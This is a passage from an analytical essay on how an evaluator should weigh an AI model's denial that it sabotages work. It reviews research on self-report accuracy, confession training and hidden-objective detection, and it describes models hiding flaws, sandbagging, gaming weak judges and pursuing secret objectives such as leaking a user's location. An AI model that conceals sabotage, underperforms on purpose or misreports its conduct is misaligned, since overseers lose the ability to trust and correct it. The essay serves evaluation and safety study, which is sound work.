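Clifford argues that scientists were entitled to trust the spectroscope when it detected hydrogen in the Sun, even though they could confirm its readings by other means only on Earth. His reason is that the instrument detects the same thing in both places, light vibrating at a certain rate, so if it were wrong about the light in one case it would be wrong in the other. Accuracy on questions we can check is a reason to trust an answer we can't check only when the same process produces both. A model may be right every time about which files it edited and still be unreliable about whether it would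 sabotage a project next month.

Coady's argument is also a problem for the evidence-only rule. When the evaluator reads the developer's logs, she takes somebody's word that they are complete and come from the right model. She can check some of this, but she will rely on other people's word to do so. No evidence is entirely free of testimony, so the rule is workable only if it requires evidence that outsiders can check, without requiring the evaluator to have confirmed every part of it herself.

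### Who has to prove what

Whether "no evidence, no acceptance" is a cautious rule depends on which claim needs the evidence. Suppose nobody has tested a model for sabotage. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the lack of evidence stops the release. But if the evaluator has to prove that it is dangerous, the release goes ahead, even if she applies the rule just as strictly.

In some evaluations, a team looks for signs of danger and everyone treats the model as safe if the team finds none. People who want to require evidence of safety before release argue that an unsafe release could do far more harm than a delay, that tests may miss the danger, and that developers have more money, staff and access than anyone checking on them. They often point to drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to supply evidence about a new medicine before selling it. The threshold calculation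 already accounts for the first reason. If the harm is 1,000 for an unsafe release and 10 for a delay, the threshold is 100 to 1, so a model with 9 to 1 odds of being safe stays unreleased until someone produces evidence. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 1 to 1, and a decision-maker would release the same model unless someone found a problem.

The demand for evidence has also worked against regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." The burden of proof in that argument fell on those who said AI was dangerous, so a shortage of evidence favoured doing nothing. Casper and colleagues compare this with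 the campaigns against tobacco and climate regulation, in which industry representatives kept asking for more research. The comparison shows that people can misuse the demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes it does, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating its supporters as one group.

They also argue that the evidence is missing partly because of who controls it. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. An absence of reported incidents is therefore good evidence of safety only if someone would have reported the incidents had they happened.

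Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because those rules are meant to produce the missing evidence.

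The threshold calculation supports Casper and colleagues if process rules cost as little as they say. Suppose that requiring logs costs the developer 1 whether or not the model is safe, and saves 50 on average if it is unsafe, because someone spots the problem earlier. The requirement is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is unsafe is above 2%, and the evaluator puts it at 10%. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the risks, which is plausible for registration but less obvious for a full outside assessment of a small developer's model. A requirement that cost 10 and saved the same 50 would be justified only if the probability were above 20%.

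### Invented priors and hidden ones

The usual objection to credence-weighting is that the evaluator can make up her prior. With costs of 1,000 and 10, the evidence she needs depends heavily on where she starts:

| Prior probability that the model is unsafe | Prior odds of safety | Likelihood ratio needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | above 100 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | above 11.1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | above 1.01 |
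| 0.5% | 199 to 1 | none |

An evaluator whose initial risk estimate is 0.5% can release the model without testing anything. Nobody has a long enough record of similar models with known outcomes to show that the estimate should be 10% instead, and safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on this kind of confidence.

The standard defence of weighing by probability is that the starting probabilities stop mattering once there is enough evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if observations keep arriving independently from the same source, Bayesian updating eventually puts almost all the probability on the true theory. The proof assumes that the true theory started with a probability above zero and that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. Sabotage can violate both assumptions. An evaluator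 who has never thought of a particular way to hide a flaw has in effect given it a probability of zero. And if a saboteur behaves perfectly whenever it is being tested, "safe" and "sabotages only outside tests" predict the same test results, so two evaluators who start at odds of 9 to 1 and 199 to 1 will never get closer, however many tests they run.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a more cautious way to use the probabilities. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one member is right. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee acts on the highest risk any member predicts, the true risk can't be higher. When some theories are more plausible than others, the calculation accounts for that, so an implausible theory doesn't automatically set the estimate. The evaluator could choose her prior in a similar way.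 If informed colleagues put the chance of sabotage anywhere from 1% to 20%, she could use 20%, which gives odds of 4 to 1 against sabotage and means she needs a ratio above 25. Somebody still has to decide whose figures count as informed, but that decision can be debated openly.

A fixed standard of evidence may be well chosen, but it still implies a prior and a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose an evaluator who never mentions probability releases any model that passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 50. If a model's prior odds of safety are 9 to 1, passing raises them to 450 to 1. If the standard is set exactly at the break-even point, it implies that releasing an unsafe model is 450 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If it is really 100 times as bad, the standard is right only for models with prior odds of 2 to 1.

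The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Clifford's principle also leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Princeton's *The Will to Believe*, an introduction to his exchange with James, notes that his question can seem to answer itself, because "insufficient" evidence is already evidence that doesn't license belief. For a decision about release, judging how much evidence is sufficient requires considering, among other things, the consequences of being wrong.

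In a 1956 response to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. An evaluator could report odds of 54 to 1, for example, and let a regulator decide how bad each kind of error would be. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows why this wouldn't remove value judgements from the evaluator's work. Douglas discusses dioxin studies in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Scientists who count the doubtful slides as tumours are more likely to overstate the danger, and those who don't are more likely to miss it. The evaluator's reviewers face the same choice before anyone calculates a probability, whenever a bug might be deliberate. If they count it as sabotage they may condemn a safe model, and if they don't they may pass an unsafe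 one.

Both objections are therefore partly right. Weighing claims by probability makes it easy to choose a convenient prior, but a fixed standard also depends on a prior that somebody chose, which is easy to overlook. Stating the prior lets critics challenge it, while fixing the standard stops the evaluator from adjusting her assumptions after she has seen the results. She can get both advantages by publishing the prior, how bad she considers each kind of error, and the resulting standard before testing starts.

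### Believing a claim and accepting it

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) suggests a way to combine the rules. Cohen treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't switch on or off at will. Acceptance, which people can choose, is a policy of using something as a premise when deciding what to do. A defence lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and still accept his innocence for the purposes of the trial.

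For safety claims, the evaluator would let everything affect what she believes, including the developer's assurances and the model's denials, but would license a release only on evidence that others can check. This preserves much of each rule's appeal. She doesn't have to pretend that a statement is worthless, and a developer can't obtain a licence through assurances alone. Acceptance can also depend on the purpose. Suppose a small trial with every action monitored would cause a loss of 40 if the model is unsafe, and refusing the trial would cause a loss of 5 if the model is safe. The odds that the model is safe must then exceed 8 to 1, and she puts them at 9 to 1. She could approve the trial without accepting the claim for general release, and the trial would produce some of the evidence she lacks, much as Clifford recommended.

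The distinction doesn't determine how much checked evidence she needs. If her prior odds are already 99 to 1, almost any favourable test result raises them above 100 to 1. She could require a minimum likelihood ratio from checked evidence alone, say 10, whatever her prior, but she would have to choose that figure using the same judgements about costs and risk as before. Unchecked statements can also influence her prior. If she settled on 9 to 1 partly because the developer described a careful training process, that unchecked description already counts towards the licence.

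Refusing a licence can cause a loss, even if the regulator describes it as a decision not to accept a safety claim. Suppose releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 1,000 and withholding a safe one causes a loss of 10. Everything the regulator knows, including unchecked statements, makes her 99.5% confident that the model is safe, but the checked evidence falls short. The expected loss is 5 if she releases the model and 9.95 if she withholds it, so the evidence-only rule makes her take the option that she expects to be worse by about 5. The best justification for the rule is its effect on other developers. It does more good than harm if it prevents at least one additional unsafe release for every 200 or so refusals like this one. That seems achievable if accepting assurances leads developers to test less, but nobody has measured the effect.

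She also needs a rule for unwelcome statements that nobody has checked, such as a model volunteering that it sometimes hides flaws. If that confession would lower her probability that the model is safe, consistency requires her to raise that probability, at least slightly, when a model that could have confessed doesn't. She therefore can't count confessions as evidence and ignore denials when she forms her beliefs. Her acceptance policy can still treat the two differently, by letting an unchecked confession block a licence but never granting one because of a denial. False confessions would then keep some safe models from being released, and with the costs at 1,000 and 10 she may think that worth it.

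The hardest case is a safety claim that no available test can check. Under the combined policy, the regulator could not license the model for general release until better tests existed, however confident she was, and people who needed it would have to wait. If she made an exception and relied on probability alone, developers would have a reason to argue that their claims were untestable too.

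## Weighing what a model says about itself

The evaluator can treat the model's denial as evidence, but how much weight to give it depends on how often safe models deny sabotaging their work and how often unsafe models deny it. Nobody knows either rate, but researchers have compared what models say about their other behaviour with what they do, and the results make some guesses much more plausible than others. Most of this research concerns models that, like hers, were not specially trained to report on themselves.

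### How well self-reports predict behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, is the fullest comparison. Its nine evaluations cover behaviour such as giving in to a user who is wrong, lying under pressure, discriminating between applicants and breaking an airline's booking policy. The researchers ran them on nine models and tested three of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

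Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the conditions are academic subjects. After the model answered a question correctly, the user insisted on a different answer, and the researchers counted how often the model gave up the right one. They also asked the model to predict that percentage for each subject, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. A model that gave the same prediction for every subject scored 0.

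The table shows the average correlation for several ways of making the prediction:

| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same past results | 0.28 |
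| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the exact test items (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

The question about AI agents in general rules out the explanation that the rise from 0.04 to 0.24 came from self-knowledge that only needed a clearer question. A model with private knowledge of its own tendencies should do better when the question is about itself, but the models did slightly worse. However, the description still addressed the model as "you", so it might have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as a fact about agents in general. The researchers therefore rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. In that version,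 which they ran on the six smaller models, the correlation was 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about a typical assistant.

Comparing a model's self-report with other models' answers tests whether the report is about that particular model. The average of the other models' answers predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answer did, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging several predictions tends to cancel out their errors. To avoid this problem, the researchers scored each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

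The useful information was in the record of a model's past results, and other models could use it just as well as the model itself. An outside model did better with the same record, but it may simply have been a better reader, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. Correlations averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

The 0.53 is calculated without asking the model anything, and it shows how much of a model's behaviour follows a pattern that other models share. The researchers use it to check whether a self-report adds anything to that pattern, not as a score that self-reports have to beat. Self-reports based on a description added no detectable information. Predictions based on the exact items added a little (a correlation of 0.12 after allowing for the shared pattern), mainly on discrimination and sycophancy, but even that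 could reflect a better reading of the questions instead of self-knowledge.

A self-report therefore mostly gives the evaluator information about AI models that she could get elsewhere. She has presumably used some of that information already in setting her prior of 10%, so she shouldn't count it again as evidence about this model. The measured behaviour of similar models is a better source for improving her prior, at least where models behave alike. The shared pattern predicted cheating for points very well (0.89) but was no use for the airline's booking policy (−0.09), where models differ a great deal. Self-reports were no use there either (0.01), although it is hard for anyone to predict how a long conversation with a customer will go.

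In the study, frontier models did no better than smaller ones at reporting on themselves, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The researchers couldn't tell whether models recognised the tests, and couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They wrote down their thirteen main predictions before scoring the final data. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. One failure counts against self-knowledge, because early data had suggested that models knew themselves better on two of the evaluations, and that advantage disappeared in the final data.

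### The flattering bias

Models answer differently when asked about themselves, usually in their own favour. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On a knowledge test, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for others, so they don't simply give lower numbers when a question is about them. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the predictions they made in advance.

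A model's prediction about itself can be more flattering than its prediction about agents in general and still be more accurate. For cheating to earn points, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, though, the predictions about themselves were 19 points too low and the general ones were only 7 points too low.

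The PropensityBench evaluation comes fairly close to the evaluator's question about sabotage. An agent works under growing pressure and can use either a safe tool or a forbidden one that works just as well. All twelve entries denied that they would ever use the forbidden tool. Three of them (GPT-5.5 at both settings, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning) never used it in the final test conditions, but the other nine did. In the cases the researchers could score, the denials understated use of the forbidden tool by 42 points on average. If the three count as safe and the nine as unsafe, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, because every entry in both groups denied the behaviour. Twelve entries are too few to settle the ratio for models in general, but they don't support one much higher than 1.

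Asking more explicitly can make a model's answers about itself less reliable. When the researchers explained that "the behaviour" meant picking a wrong answer to earn points, one Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%. The evaluator's question about sabotage is at least as incriminating, so she should expect nearly every model to answer no, whether or not it sabotages work in practice.

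Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, found a similar gap in everyday work such as planning a trip or setting limits on a child's tablet. They recorded how models carried out 86 tasks and classified the behaviour on 23 points, such as when a model asks questions and whether it cites sources. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire and told them to describe their typical behaviour, not the ideal.

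One question concerned what a model does after a user criticises its work. In 96.4% of answers, the models chose "explicit admission", which means naming their own mistake and correcting it. In the recorded tasks, they did this only 22.9% of the time. All 14 models gave this answer more often than any other, but it was the most common behaviour for only one of them. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it will admit its mistakes.

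These two percentages exaggerate the error somewhat. A model that admits its mistakes 40% of the time, more often than it does anything else, could truthfully choose "explicit admission" in every questionnaire. A fairer measure is how often a model's most common answer matched its most common behaviour. The two matched on 50.9% of the points, compared with 33.3% for random choices. But the answers matched other models' behaviour almost as often (48.7%), so they again gave little information about the particular model. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of points and the other models' on 31.8%. Some newer models may know themselves better, but with only 23 points per model, the difference could also be chance.

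Song and colleagues warn against concluding that models always describe themselves favourably. Models reported applying users' requirements inconsistently in 67.9% of answers, but the researchers saw this only 27.4% of the time. Models can therefore overstate how often they show a fault, which will affect how much weight an admission deserves as evidence.

### From answers to actions

Even an honest and well-informed answer might not apply to the way the model will be used. The evaluator asks it a short question in a chat window, but customers will give it a code editor, a terminal and a long list of tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring behaviour from such answers assumes that the answers carry over from a bare language model to the same model working as an agent, and that behaviour in the situations described carries over to the full range of real ones.

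They concentrate on the step from model to agent and find four differences:

- **What the model reads.** A question puts the moral issue in plain view, while real work buries it among routine files and messages.
- **What it can do.** It can answer the question with "yes" or "no", but an agent can combine dozens of small edits, each of which looks harmless.
- **How long it works.** An answer takes one turn. An agent reacts to what happens after each step, so a problem may develop only after hours of work.
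- **How it processes information.** An agent's software may prompt it to plan, reason at length or consult its earlier notes.

Any of these could change what the model does. In the most relevant studies they cite, models usually refused harmful requests in chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out. They also point out that models often answer differently when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. If a model predicts under one wording that it would sabotage a project and under another that it wouldn't, at least one prediction is wrong.

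Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is weaker for this purpose. For example, they cite a result in which extra software raised a model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which is a change in capability rather than propensity. They call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Their argument is best read as a demand for proof that questionnaire answers carry over to behavior, which anyone relying on a questionnaire ought to supply.

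The step from model to agent can't fully explain poor self-reports, because models also predict their own behavior badly without it. In the sycophancy evaluation, which takes place entirely in chat, the correlation was only 0.03. Testing the model with its tools would address the objection about agents, but asking it better questions about those tools probably wouldn't fix its self-reports.

### When models describe themselves accurately

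The best evidence on the other side comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, from February 2026, used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

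At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves. Some questions were direct, such as a choice between "harmless" and "harmful". Others were indirect, asking the models to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The researchers gave the models no examples of their own behaviour. Across 15 versions of the models, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79, compared with the 0.04 in *Strangers to Themselves*.

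The 0.79 measures whether versions that behave worse than others also rate themselves worse, while the 0.04 measures whether a model can predict the situations in which it will behave worse. A person may know that they have a bad temper and still be unable to predict which meetings they will lose it in. The evaluator wants to know whether her model is one of those that sabotage their work. That is closer to the comparison between versions, so she can't dismiss the 0.79.

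However, the misalignment in these models was severe and affected nearly everything they did, and the models had not been trained to hide it. A narrow tendency to sabotage certain programs might not show up in a general self-description. The high ratings also might not reflect any knowledge the models have of their own behaviour. If the training gave them something like a villain's personality, they might describe themselves as harmful because that is how a villain talks. Asking the same models about AI assistants in general would help to distinguish these explanations. If they described all assistants as harmful, their answers about themselves would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

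The self-ratings were also least reliable after the attempt to realign the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models trained on wrong trivia answers fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after realignment, but their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model recovered well, while the two smaller ones remained quite harmful but rated themselves as much safer. A developer who retrained a faulty model and then asked it whether the problem was gone could easily get a wrong answer.

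Other research on introspection, a model's access to its own internal states, also gives mixed support. The February paper cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code or make risky decisions and found that the models could later describe these habits without seeing examples. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, and took the models' success as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that others lack. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models can introspect to some extent on their internal activity, and that more capable models do this better.

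*Strangers to Themselves* suggests how these findings could be true while ordinary self-reports remain poor. When a model predicts the second word of its answer to a particular question, the information it needs may already be present in the computation that would produce the answer. A rate, such as how often it hides a flaw in a thousand tasks, emerges only when the model does the tasks, so no single computation contains it. This is an interpretation that the researchers haven't proved. If they are right, a model could introspect well about what it is doing now and still report its tendencies poorly.

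### What a denial is worth

The evaluator can now choose rates that fit this evidence, though they remain guesses. She assumes that 99% of safe models would deny a hidden tendency to sabotage their work. She puts the figure at 95% for unsafe models, because a few might be as openly misaligned as the retrained versions of GPT-4.1. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then:

**0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04**

Her odds that the model is safe rise from 9 to 1 to about 9.4 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 9.6%. The same result is easier to see with 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe:

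| The model's answer | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that a model giving this answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the tendency | 891 | 95 | 9.6% |
| Admits the tendency | 9 | 5 | 36% |

An admission has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2, so it lowers the odds of safety to 1.8 to 1 and raises the chance of danger to about 36%.

Before hearing the denial, she needed further evidence with a ratio above 11.1 to release the model. Now she needs a ratio above about 10.7, so the denial has saved her almost no testing.

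She also has to count the denial only once, because a model that denies something once will probably deny it again for the same reason. If she asked the same question 59 times and multiplied the ratios as though the 59 denials were independent, her odds would pass 100 to 1 and she could release the model without testing it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated predictions were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, but still poor, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it is true.

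Screening out models that admit the tendency also slightly raises the share of the remaining unsafe models that would always conceal it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 unsafe models would always conceal the tendency, and that a quarter of the other 20 would admit it when asked. After those five are removed, 95 unsafe models remain, and the share that would always conceal it has risen from 80% to 84%. The five removed would have been among the easiest to catch anyway.

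### Why an admission can say more

A denial lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.6%, while an admission raises it to 36%, because admissions are rare. Nearly every model denies the tendency, so the evaluator already expected a denial. Only 14 models in 1,000 admit it, and an unsafe model is five times as likely to do so as a safe one. The two chances still average 10% when weighted by how often she would hear each answer, since the small decrease is common and the large increase is rare.

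Because 95% of unsafe models deny the tendency, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 even if every safe model denied it too. A denial alone could justify release only if fewer than 9% of unsafe models denied the tendency.

How strongly an admission suggests danger depends mostly on how often safe models admit to something they don't do. If only 1 safe model in 1,000 did so, instead of 1 in 100, an admission would have a ratio of 0.02 and raise the chance of danger to 85%. If 5% of safe models did so, the ratio would be 1 and an admission would not change the chance of danger. With the evaluator's figures, 9 of the 14 models that admit the tendency are safe, so she would be wrong to treat an admission as proof.

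Safe models can make false admissions for several reasons. They may exaggerate an ordinary fault, as the models in *AGENTHABIT* did when they overstated how inconsistently they applied users' requirements. They may also count accidental bugs as hidden flaws if the question doesn't explain the difference. Leading questions can also produce false admissions. *Strangers to Themselves* tried casual wording, assurances that other models do this all the time, and prompts that discouraged an answer of zero. Some of these made models admit more, but across the variations, forcing more admissions made the answers less accurate, so a confession that comes only after repeated pressing reflects the evaluator's questions more than the model.

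An admission could even point towards safety. Suppose she counts "I can't rule it out" as an admission. A careful, honest model might well give that answer, while a model that was hiding something would give a flat denial. If 10% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones gave it, the ratio would be 2 and the odds of safety would rise to 18 to 1. She should therefore decide in advance whether to count this answer as an admission, a denial or neither.

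Asking the model is still worthwhile when an admission would change her decision. It wouldn't change her decision on general release, since she would withhold the model at 9 to 1 anyway. The small monitored trial needs odds above 8 to 1 that the model is safe. She would go ahead after a denial, but an admission lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1, and she would refuse. Among 1,000 models, she would refuse the 14 that admitted the tendency. Refusing the nine safe ones would cause a loss of 45, at 5 each, but refusing the five unsafe ones would avoid a loss of 200, at 40 each. Asking takes a minute and reduces the total loss by 155.

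An admission is also more useful if it contains details. "I sometimes hide flaws" is hard to check, but if the model says "I left out the test for expired cards in the payment program", an evaluator knows which file to open. If the test is missing, she has direct evidence of the flaw and no longer has to rely on the model's word, though she still has to find out whether the model left it out on purpose. If the test is there, the admission was false, at least about that file. A denial rarely includes anything this specific for her to check.

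## Making a model's reports more trustworthy

The model's denial barely changed the evaluator's odds because she assumed that 95% of unsafe models would deny the tendency too. If developers could train models so that most of the unsafe ones admitted it, a denial would be much stronger evidence of safety. Several teams have tried this, and others have built lie detectors, which look for signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity that it doesn't believe its own output.

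### How confession training works

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write what the company calls a confession, a second output that reports on the model's own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the operator and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
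3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model, which scores outputs during training, scores only the report. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
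5. Training makes high-scoring reports more likely. The score never affects the reward for the answer.

Ordinary training usually combines correctness, style, helpfulness and safety in one reward, so admitting failure can lower a model's score. With confession training, a model that cheats on a programming task without being caught by the tests keeps the reward for passing and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used the confession step 25% of the time and kept those examples separate from the ones that rewarded good work.

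The reward model doesn't need a record of which rules the model broke, so developers can train confessions on almost any task, not only on tests built to tempt a model into lying.

### Why honesty could earn more reward

Models often learn to fool reward models, and nothing obvious stops them from doing the same in a confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. In their example, a coding problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. In the confession, a false claim to have solved the problem might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest model can show how the trick worked. If the reward model accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

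OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the same judge scored both the letter and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words, and the judge became worse at spotting the failures as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

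A wrong word count is easy to prove once someone points it out, but a hidden flaw in a program may be very hard to find if nobody does. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of honest admissions but misses 95% of well-hidden flaws. A model that reports "no problems" would then be rewarded more often than one that confesses, so training would teach it to conceal the flaw. The word-count experiment is somewhat reassuring because training favored honesty even though the model could fool the judge. But it doesn't show that training would favor honesty when the model is better at hiding a flaw than the judge is at finding one, which is the evaluator's main worry.

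### How often the confessions were wrong

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including scheming, cheating and inventing facts. It reported an average false negative rate of 4.4% across the evaluations. This is the share of all answers in which the model both broke the rules and failed to confess, although Quartz described it as how often the model fails to confess when it breaks the rules. An evaluator needs the rate Quartz described. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, a blog post about the research, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed about 74% of the time on average, so it failed to confess about 26% of the time.

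Both figures can be right. If a model broke the rules in 170 of 1,000 answers and confessed to 126 of them, the 44 it didn't confess to would be 4.4% of all its answers but 26% of its violations.

The rates also varied between tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the paper, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. In the five that tested for invented facts, it made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases it confessed to inventing something when it hadn't, and in 42.2% it correctly reported no invention, so it falsely confessed on about one in five answers that contained no inventions. The published shares add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.

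OpenAI reports that nearly all of the missed confessions came from honest confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. This is less alarming than deliberate concealment, but if hardly any of the confessions were deliberate lies, an evaluator can't tell from the experiments whether the training would make a determined liar honest. Barak and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from clearer reports. Before training, the model was often unsure whether the behaviour had happened. Afterwards, it was more likely to admit that the behaviour had broken an instruction.

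In one test, confessions seemed to get worse after training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model was less likely to confess fully. Barak and colleagues read the transcripts and found that it usually admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. They treat most of these confessions as borderline. Leaving out the motive would matter for sabotage too, although the evaluator's rule for counting hidden flaws doesn't depend on motive.

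Confessions also follow a fixed form, so they can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought sometimes reveals these problems. In their tests, a monitor reading the chain of thought often did better than one reading confessions, though many of those tests didn't suit confessions. But confessions work even when the model answers without writing any reasoning first.

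### Training a model to admit small mistakes

Confession training rewards honest reports on many kinds of task. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested self-report fine-tuning, which takes much less training. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations, none of which mentioned secret goals.

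The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, which they told it to keep secret. In one task it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and in another it had to book American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

They scored the replies with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

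**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its recall and F1 were both 0. After the training, F1 rose to 0.98. The false positive rate, meaning how often the model claimed a hidden objective when it had none, was between 0% and 1%. The test used equal numbers of cases with and without an objective, so these figures imply a true positive rate of about 96% to 97%.

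If the same rates applied to sabotage, a denial would be at least 25 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The evaluator's odds that the model is safe would rise from 9 to 1 to at least 225 to 1, above the 100 to 1 she needs for release.

She has good reasons not to use those rates. The hidden objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat something it could read, whereas a tendency to sabotage would come from training and might not be written anywhere. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to objectives a model acquires in training. The interrogation also detected whether the model had received a secret instruction, not whether it had carried it out. The model carried out the instruction in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the task.

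Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less obedient to system instructions rather than more honest. The order to keep its objective secret was a system instruction, and when such instructions conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

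Their other experiments give some idea of why the training worked. When the model learned to admit mistakes that the researchers had inserted into its answers, but didn't learn to make those mistakes itself, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. The team also tested very hard questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly. Training it to judge those answers by the official answer key removed most of the benefit, while training it to report what it apparently believed restored much of it. This suggests that developers who reward the "right" confession when the model sincerely disagrees may be teaching it to say things it doesn't believe.

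A model taught to make mistakes gave false answers 39% of the time on new questions of the same kind. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also tried leaving the working model unchanged and training a separate copy to read its transcripts and answer the questions about them. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent secondary aim that the prompt supplied as a cover story.

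In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) also got their best results with fairly general methods, including prompts that encouraged honesty and training on generic anti-deception examples.

### Reports fitted to one model

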